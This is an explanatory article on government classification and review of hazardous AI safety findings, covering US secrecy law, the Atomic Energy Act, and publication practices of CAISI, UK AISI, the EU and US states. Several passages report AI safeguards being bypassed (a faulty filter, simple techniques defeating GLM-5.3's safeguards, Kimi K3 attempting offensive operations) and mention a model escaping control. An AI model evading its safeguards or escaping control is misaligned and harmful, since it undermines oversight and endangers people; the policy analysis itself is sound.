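# Government classification and state review of hazardous AI safety findings

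## What a hazardous finding is and how governments keep information secret

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of this work involves trying to cause that harm under controlled conditions. Researchers ask a model to help break into a computer network, or check whether it can coach an amateur through laboratory work needed to make a weapon. If the model succeeds, the researchers have a result that defenders want and attackers could use. Governments already have ways to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, most of which they developed for military and nuclear secrets. People who work on AI disagree about whether governments should use them for AI safety findings.

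A hazardous finding is a result of AI safety research whose publication could help someone cause serious harm. The definition excludes results that are only alarming or embarrassing, such as a paper showing that a chatbot flatters its users. It also excludes discoveries about how to build more capable models, which are the subject of much of the writing on secrecy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments and developers may need to restrict what people publish, but they are mainly concerned with "algorithmic secrets", the techniques behind powerful models. Their arguments apply only partly to safety findings, because the public also learns about dangers from those findings.

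### The parts of a finding

In an invented example, a private laboratory asks 200 adults with no scientific training to attempt a harmless stand-in for one difficult step in making a dangerous substance. Half use an ordinary search engine, and 8 of those 100 succeed. The other half also use a commercial AI model, and 31 of 100 succeed. The model raises the success rate by 23 percentage points, almost quadrupling it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is about 12 to 34 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

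In an earlier pilot, another 100 volunteers simply typed their questions into the model, and only 10 succeeded, hardly better than with the search engine. The success rate jumped after the laboratory's staff found a better way to use the model and taught it to the next group. While doing this, they noticed that the safety filter on the publicly sold product fails in certain circumstances. The company has not fixed it yet.

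This finding has five parts:

- The bare fact that a danger exists: a model on the market can help untrained people with this task.
- The size of the effect: 31 successes in 100 against 8.
- The test materials: the task instructions, the marking scheme and the records of what the successful volunteers did.
- The elicitation method, which is the technique a tester uses to bring out the most a model can do. Here it is whatever turned 10 successes into 31.
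- The unfixed weakness in a deployed product: the faulty filter.

Some parts of the finding would help an attacker much more than others. A marking scheme that separates right answers from wrong ones is, in effect, a set of correct instructions. The bare fact contains no instructions, but an attacker could learn from it which tool to try. The elicitation method would probably work on other companies' models, including any that people can download and keep, so it stays dangerous for a long time. But other laboratories need the method too, because without it they will repeat the pilot, see 10 successes and report that there is no problem. The faulty filter is dangerous only until the company fixes it.

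A finding's results can't be fully separated from its method. Publishing both the pilot result and the final one reveals that a better method exists and roughly how much it improves the result, even without a description of the method.

### Ordinary classification in the United States

Classification is a formal government decision that information is secret. Only cleared people may then see it, and unauthorised disclosure is punishable. American presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, without Congress. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as Lauren Harper notes in her September 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

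The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs US classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. In August 2026 its director, Michael Thomas, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the classification rules. The notices that ISOO (2026) has posted since then, up to 4 November, give no sign of a replacement. Officials discussed reform in 2024, but the talks produced no new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

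Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must belong to one of eight subject categories, which include scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably result from a leak.

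The expected damage also sets the level. If disclosed, Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about whether to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. The rule on doubt gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court.

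Few people can make an original classification decision. This authority belongs to the president, the vice president, the agency heads and other officials the president designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. For fiscal year 2024, ISOO counted 1,661 delegations in 19 agencies: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential.

That small number understates how much secrecy the system produces. The authorised officials write classification guides, which list the elements of a subject that staff must treat as secret. Staff without that authority then apply the guides to new documents, which is called derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. An agency that tests AI models could work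 the same way. If an official approved a guide entry covering, say, novices' success rates on biological tasks, staff would mark every later result of that kind as secret without having to consider whether that particular result could cause harm.

Officials can also classify part of a document and release the rest. The Obama administration's order requires agencies to mark which portions are secret and, whenever practicable, to move a small secret portion into a separate addendum. Under today's rules, an agency that had run the invented test itself could therefore publish the bare fact and classify the marking scheme. Officials may also classify a compilation of public items if the combination reveals something new that meets the standards for classification. A government survey of published ways to get around safety filters might qualify.

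Under the order, the classifying official also sets an end date for secrecy, based on how long the information will stay sensitive. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is 10 years, which the official may extend to 25. A few subjects, including key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay secret longer. Ten years is a long time in AI, especially for a filter that the company may repair within weeks.

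The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. These bans would stop an agency from classifying an AI test to hide its staff's mistakes, or a sound test to spare a favoured company embarrassment. Officials also may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This rule gives academic researchers little protection for hazardous findings, because a result about weapons or cyberattacks is clearly related to national security almost by definition, and classifying officials decide whether it is.

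### Why a private laboratory's finding normally falls outside

For AI, the ownership condition matters most. The Obama administration's order defines "information" as knowledge that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. If the hypothetical laboratory paid for its own test and used its own staff, no official can classify the result under the order, however dangerous it is. The order's penalties apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so a laboratory with no such tie would not face them.

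Companies sometimes send NASA private proposals that it decides not to support. If NASA believes such a proposal would merit classification under government jurisdiction, its regulation *Proprietary information* provides that the agency should tell the company why safeguarding would be appropriate. The company may ignore this advice.

So the legal line depends on who did the work, not on how dangerous the result is. If a government tester such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, had measured the same 31 successes in 100, the government could have classified the number. Contractors and grantees are closer to the government's side of the line. If one of them produces information it believes needs classification, it must protect the information and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.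 The law is less clear when a private laboratory voluntarily gives officials a copy of its finding. The government controls its own copy and could classify its own analysis, but the order gives it no obvious control over what the laboratory already knows.

*Can information generated by private entities*, a Department of Energy rule, lets the secretary or deputy secretary declare even privately generated nuclear information to be Restricted Data, which US law treats as secret unless it is declassified. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI.

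### Other controls on information

Classification is one of several ways governments restrict information, though people often use "classify" for any of them. Governments can apply most of the others to a private laboratory more easily.

A secure channel is a protected route for sending a finding to officials or chosen partners without publishing it. It might be an encrypted mailbox, a cleared contact at an agency or a standing arrangement for early access to models. The channel protects the finding only in transit, so the laboratory can still publish it afterward unless it has promised not to. Early access to models can be voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to give the government a month with advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of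 AI executive order* (2026).

In prepublication review, an outside body examines a manuscript before it is published. The review can be voluntary, as when an author asks a panel of biologists to look for dangerous detail, or compulsory, as when a former intelligence officer submits a memoir under a secrecy agreement. It is only advice if the author makes the final decision, but if the state does, and the author never signed an agreement to be reviewed, it becomes a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. US courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the same objection to any law that classified private AI research.

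Export control restricts sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, usually by requiring a licence. It can apply to information regardless of who owns it or whether it is secret at home. Mark and Scher recount a 1990s dispute over Snuffle, an encryption algorithm that a researcher named Bernstein wrote as an academic project. US rules listed encryption software among munitions, and Bernstein argued that the licence requirement left him unable to teach the algorithm, present it at conferences or publish it. Although nobody had classified Snuffle, the practical result for him looked much like secrecy. A district court agreed that the software was speech, but the litigation never produced a binding precedent.

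Contractual confidentiality binds only those who sign, and the penalty for a breach is usually losing the contract or paying damages. Governments can use it to keep a great deal of information secret without classifying anything. Will (2026) reports in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* that, under an executive order of 20 November 2026, agencies should consider ending contracts with companies, or barring them from future work, if they fail to tell the White House about requests from Congress or to follow White House instructions on what to withhold. But according to Inside Defense, John Young, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told officials in an earlier memo not to restrict disclosure of contracted fundamental research unless it was classified. Whether an AI laboratory with a government contract can publish could therefore depend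 on the terms it signed.

### Four positions

Some writers would make certain AI findings secret by law no matter who produced them, following the model of nuclear secrecy. Mark and Scher call this sound policy despite the constitutional obstacles. Others want governments to test models in secret and share the results only with those who can act on them, such as the developer or the operators of the systems at risk. A third group would publish findings after experts have reviewed them and removed the dangerous details. A fourth group would publish everything unless someone can show the specific harm that publication would cause.

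## What government AI testers publish and what they hold back

Government testers already hold many dangerous results and have developed ways of handling them. The American and British institutes test models themselves and choose what to release. The European Union, California and New York rely mainly on reports that developers write, some of which only officials see.

### How models reach the American testers

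American developers provide their models to CAISI under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. CAISI downloads these open-weight models and runs them on its own cloud servers without needing permission.

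The agreements cover testing before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers frequently supply versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, because refusals would keep testers from measuring how much a model could help someone who got past them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

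The TRAINS task force draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The administration did not disclose the terms of the company agreements, and the task force did not name the tests it would use. A full result can therefore reach the developer and officials in several departments without the public learning that the test took place. Executive Order 14409 has since added a separate route for the models with the strongest cyber capabilities.

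### Forty evaluations and about five reports

NIST said in its May 2026 announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. About five were public by then. Two were joint tests with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The other three were of Chinese models.

The proportion published may be lower than five in 40. NIST wrote of "more than 40 such evaluations" straight after describing its agreements with developers, so the total probably leaves out the Chinese models, which were not covered by any agreement. If so, the public has seen two in 40, or 5 per cent. Developers sometimes describe CAISI's tests in their own documents, which adds a little information, but they decide what to mention.

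CAISI's reports on Chinese models, including those it published after the June halt, form most of its public record:

| Model | Published | Main result | Censorship results included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | V3.1 solved 36.7% of tasks on CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill; OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 65.6% | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 50.5% on the same test | Yes |
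| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the leading US models | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the leading US models reached step 28.5 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model | No (cyber only) |

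The DeepSeek V4 Pro report shows how an independent tester can give the public a different assessment from the developer's. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 78. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad.

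CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score per model using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, then rescales the abilities into points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. A score like this is about the safest way to publish the size of an effect, because nobody can work back from it to a task or a method.

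Government testers would keep some material secret even if every AI model were harmless. CAISI, for example, does not publish PortBench's tasks. They involve rewriting command-line tools, which is not dangerous, but a developer that obtained them could train its model on them and make its score meaningless.

### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction.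 The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess these systems.

None of these accounts mentions a classification decision. An instruction to stop publishing does not have to meet the conditions for classification, and it does not carry the penalties for disclosing classified information. As long as staff comply, though, it keeps findings from the public just as classification would.

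The silence lasted less than six weeks, at least for Chinese models. On 17 July NIST (2026) released a 21-page study of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) handles cyber and biological results differently, which helps show what the testers will publish and what they hold back.

On cybersecurity, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It described its private set of 30 malicious requests by type, including sabotage and evading common defences, without printing them. On biology, it reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. It described the questions only as a private selection of sensitive queries.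 CAISI graded whether a model answered and how fully, but not whether the answer was correct, so a would-be attacker cannot tell from the results whether GLM-5.2's answers are reliable.

The report also gives scores for the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 alongside those for GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the tests with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. The June instruction, whatever it covered, did not stop CAISI from publishing these scores for leading American models.

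### The joint statement on Kimi K3

Six days later, on 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Defenders therefore had a few days' notice of the cyber capabilities of a model that anyone would soon be able to download and keep.

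The institutes ran two main tests. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest publicly released models completed it in six and seven attempts.

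The institutes disclosed the limits of these results. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers built in. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only some of the tests, and the overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

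Of the five parts of a finding, the institutes published the bare fact, the size of the effect and a weakness in the deployed product. They gave the size of the test network but not the flaws in it. They only outlined the elicitation method, giving details such as the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. These omissions make the results harder for outsiders to check. For example, a week before the joint statement, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench. The joint statement gives 24 and does not explain the difference.

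### The missing censorship results

In its early reports on Chinese models, CAISI also measured propaganda. It found in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The administration had told CAISI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to do this research and, "as appropriate", publish it.

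Publication of the results then stopped, according to press reports. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited those reports in a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published on 13 August. The letter also cites reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

The June halt does not explain the missing censorship results. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report, which CAISI published on 1 May, more than five weeks before the *Journal*'s story, also contains none. Hazard is not a plausible reason either, since a table showing how often a chatbot repeats party slogans would not help anyone cause serious harm. CAISI may have dropped the test, or may still run it and share the results only with officials.

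### The position in November 2026

In November the centre took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

NIST's news list for the centre includes the July and September model reports, a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also describe the centre's assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out on 17 September. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of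 simulated tests.

The list contains no report devoted to an American model since 2024, and that was already true before June. Since the halt, what gets published seems to depend on whose model it is. This is defensible, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it, so a government report reveals little that an attacker could not quickly learn, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a great deal. But the practice also spares American companies, and because nobody has published the June instruction, outsiders cannot tell which consideration mattered.

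### The British institute

UK AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for early access, since no British law obliges them to submit models. In February 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it planned to publish a selection of its evaluation results and leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential because, as with PortBench, revealing them could let people manipulate the tests. The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models that it identified only by colours.

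It has since become much more willing to identify the models it tests, at least in cyber evaluations. It published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 that covered benchmarks, simulated networks and the model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model was among the strongest it had tested and the second to complete one of its multi-step simulated attacks. Publishing this much is a generous reading of "a selection" in the 2024 policy. OpenAI's commercial interest in a quiet launch evidently did not make the result too sensitive to publish.

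UK AISI also delays publishing some results. In July 2026 it published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside figures from similar internal tests in 2025, at least half a year after those tests. By then stronger models were available, so the old scores were of little use to attackers but still helped readers see the trend.

### Confidential reports to the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

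A developer that signs the code sends the AI Office its general safety framework. By the time a model goes on the European market, the developer must also send a Model Report with its risk estimates, its test methods and results, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samples from a test of dangerous biology could themselves be hazardous. Developers must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

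The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except that a developer may black out what national security law requires it to hide. If the United States made a category of AI findings secret by law, American companies would have to remove those findings from their European reports, and the AI Office would be judging the riskiest models without the most important information.

The public gets much less information. Developers publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Act requires officials to maintain confidentiality. From 2 August 2026, it also lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

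### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. Its main requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

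Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. Companies decide what to redact without the state's prior approval, though the state can look into those decisions later.

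About every three months, the companies also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

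New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law on what companies must publish and may redact, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

These laws concern what developers know about their own models, so they are a poor fit for the private laboratory in the invented example. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the statute reserves that term for events such as a model's escape from control that injures someone. The laboratory has found a danger, but no such event has occurred. It can write to the company or to an official it knows, but none of these laws was designed to handle reports of findings like this.

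### Sharing between institutes

CAISI and UK AISI also belong to an international network of government institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members agreed to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tried to work out what that phrase should mean for the two institutes whose countries host leading AI companies.

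Thurnherr's method asks whether a piece of information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The answers sort information into three categories:

- "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default: lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect.
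- The "Gray Area", for decision case by case: preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts, results for models already on the market, and detailed evaluation methods, including ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities.
- "High Trust" information, which the institutes should keep out of the network for now: test results for unreleased models, early access to those models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and secrets such as model weights.

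Much of the reasoning concerns companies' trust, since developers who cooperate voluntarily may stop handing things over if an institute shares too widely. The other concern is leaks. A leaked result can do harm even without a method attached, because it may point a malicious group towards an approach it had not thought promising. However, Thurnherr says sharing also reduces duplicated work, increases agreement on standards, and leads to fewer conflicting demands on companies. Another risk is that institutes that share everything will all copy the same methods and make the same mistakes.

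Elicitation methods seem to belong in Thurnherr's "Gray Area", though the scheme may understate the harm of withholding them. An institute without a good method could underrate a dangerous model, as the invented laboratory did in its pilot. The institutes least able to develop their own methods are also the ones that large institutes have most reason to see as a leak risk.

The categories apply to the whole network, and Thurnherr allows for sharing "High Trust" information with particular allies. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release involved this kind of sharing. Kimi K3 was an easier case because no agreement with Moonshot was at stake and the weights were about to become public. Thurnherr expects the scheme to need frequent revision, partly because companies' goodwill would matter less if governments gained the power to compel disclosure.

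## The case for making some AI findings secret by law

None of the arrangements described so far would let the US government stop the private laboratory in the invented example from posting all five parts of its finding online. Some writers want Congress to close that gap with a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes a whole subject secret no matter who does the work.

### How the Atomic Energy Act works

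Congress passed the first version of the Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. Both versions rest on the category of Restricted Data. Under the definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, this covers all information concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

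Information leaves the category only when officials declassify it or move it to a related one.

The definition has no exception for private work. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who thinks of a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could, at least hypothetically, claim a right to seize. Apart from the Invention Secrecy Act, which covers patent applications, this was the only law the government used to assert national security controls over private information.

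Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that information within the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment it originates, without any official having to decide that it is, and that the government's only power over the label is to remove it. This is the "born secret" doctrine, which Quist calls "born classified". Its rationale is that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it has to be controlled immediately.

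Senator McMahon's first draft, introduced in December 1945, was narrower than the final law. It would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada arrived early in 1946, and Congress eventually concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable and put them all under control. The 1954 Act let industry see some of the secrets and told officials to encourage the exchange of scientific information, but it kept the born secret rule.

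The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* allows a life sentence for someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Someone without that intent, but with "reason to believe" that others will use the data in that way, faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. These penalties apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully. Acquiring Restricted Data is also a crime, but only for someone who intends the injury or the advantage.

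A stricter rule applies to people with government ties. Under the U.S. Code section *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, present and former officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees commit an offence if they knowingly give the data to an unauthorised person, whatever they think that person will do with it. The statute's maximum fine is $12,500.

The Act also allows the government to step in before anything leaks, and this is the provision that matters most to a would-be publisher. If the responsible agency judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an order forbidding it.

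Today's Department of Energy rules are milder than the doctrine. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers Restricted Data (RD) and two categories derived from it. New information becomes Restricted Data only if it fits the definition and its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk" to the country's defence and security. The director of the Office of Classification decides this by considering factors such as whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or a state seeking a bomb, and whether the public would benefit from discussing it. If there is significant doubt, the director may not classify the information. If the information is private, the secretary or deputy secretary must decide in writing and announce that a decision has been made.

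These rules fit awkwardly with the doctrine. According to Quist, an official can only recognise a secret that already exists, but under the rules an official seems to create one. A private researcher would much prefer the second reading, because then nothing of theirs becomes secret until a named person says so. But a regulation can't repeal a statute, and a cautious researcher would not risk ten years in prison by relying on that reading.

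### A willing owner and an unwilling publisher

The public announcement requirement dates from 1998, when the department responded to criticism of the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. The department's first such announcement concerned SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a way to enrich uranium with lasers that the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing since 1992. USEC, an American company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process in 1996. In June 2001 a notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements" of it, without naming them.

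Secrecy News reported that the government had not used the Act on privately held information for more than twenty years. SILEX promised to be cheaper than existing methods of enrichment, which would make both reactor fuel and bomb material cheaper to produce. The owners did not contest the decision, which an official called "non-adversarial". This is unsurprising, because companies rarely want to publish a valuable industrial process, and classification also keeps competitors out. The case shows that officials can easily make private work secret when the owner doesn't object, but it is little guide to what would happen with a laboratory whose purpose is to publish.

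*United States v. The Progressive* is the better guide to that, and Mark and Scher describe it as the only case in which a court has squarely addressed born secrets. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and built the article from publicly available material. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. It accepted that the information was in the public domain but argued that the danger lay in explaining concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

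Judge Warren, who heard the case in federal district court, had some misgivings but granted a preliminary injunction, a very rare prior restraint that barred publication while the case went on. According to Mark and Scher, he reasoned that freedom of speech could not be so absolute as to protect information capable of destroying the speakers.

The judge also had to consider scienter, the knowledge or intent that makes an act an offence. The magazine's editors did not want to injure the United States, so the government had to show they had reason to believe the article would be used to do so. According to Zhang and Henderson, the judge did not examine the editors' state of mind before publication. Once the government had shown that the information was potentially injurious, the court seemed to assume the editors had reason to believe it would be used to cause injury. If later courts did the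 same, the scienter requirement would protect almost nobody. A safety researcher's good motives would be no defence, because proof that the finding was dangerous would also count as proof that the researcher should have known.

No higher court considered the point. Before the appeal was decided, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing the information, and the government dropped the case. The ruling binds no other court. Morland later complained, in a passage that Mark and Scher quote, that the Act covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, and so removes First Amendment protection from discussion of the one policy that has ever threatened the nation's survival. Similarly, a law that kept secret how well AI models help amateurs with weapons would restrict debate about whether companies should sell those models.

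### Why a similar law for AI might make sense

The best argument for secrecy by law is that publication is permanent. Officials who wrongly withhold a finding can release it later, but a laboratory that wrongly publishes one can't recall the copies that thousands of people already have. When nobody is sure how dangerous a result is, it seems sensible to withhold it. This argument is strongest for elicitation methods, which keep working on models that people have downloaded. It is weaker for the bare fact that a product on sale is dangerous, because the harm people suffer while that fact is secret can't be undone either.

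The other half of the argument is that laboratories outside government may make the discovery, and several may make it. Suppose that twenty laboratories independently discover the same way of getting dangerous help out of a model, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so at least one of these careful laboratories would publish the method nearly two times in three. Voluntary restraint fails if even one laboratory publishes. A law would apply to every laboratory, or at least to every American one.

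A secrecy law could also make a difference without catching everyone who broke it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls the figure speculative. It also concerns long research programmes that need money and staff, whereas one person can publish a hazardous finding in an afternoon.

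### Most proposals concern something else

Almost nobody has written a detailed proposal for making AI safety findings secret by law. The well-known proposals mainly target capability research, which is work on making AI systems more powerful, and cover safety findings mostly by accident.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forceful case for state secrecy in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the weights of advanced models and the "algorithmic secrets" behind them from foreign spies, especially China's. Those secrets could give as much advantage as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power, and the series compares them with the blueprints of a bomber or submarine. Aschenbrenner argued that companies will underinvest in security because it slows each of them down while the whole country benefits, and that only a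 government can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison. Aschenbrenner therefore expected researchers to need security clearances and to work in sealed rooms built for classified material.

Supporters of secrecy rely largely on the example of physicists who withheld graphite measurements from German scientists in 1940. They cite safety mainly as a reason to stay ahead, since a country with a lead of a year or two has time to be careful. This argument doesn't require hiding evidence that a model is dangerous, because a government that wanted its developers to use their lead for safety work would need that evidence to circulate.

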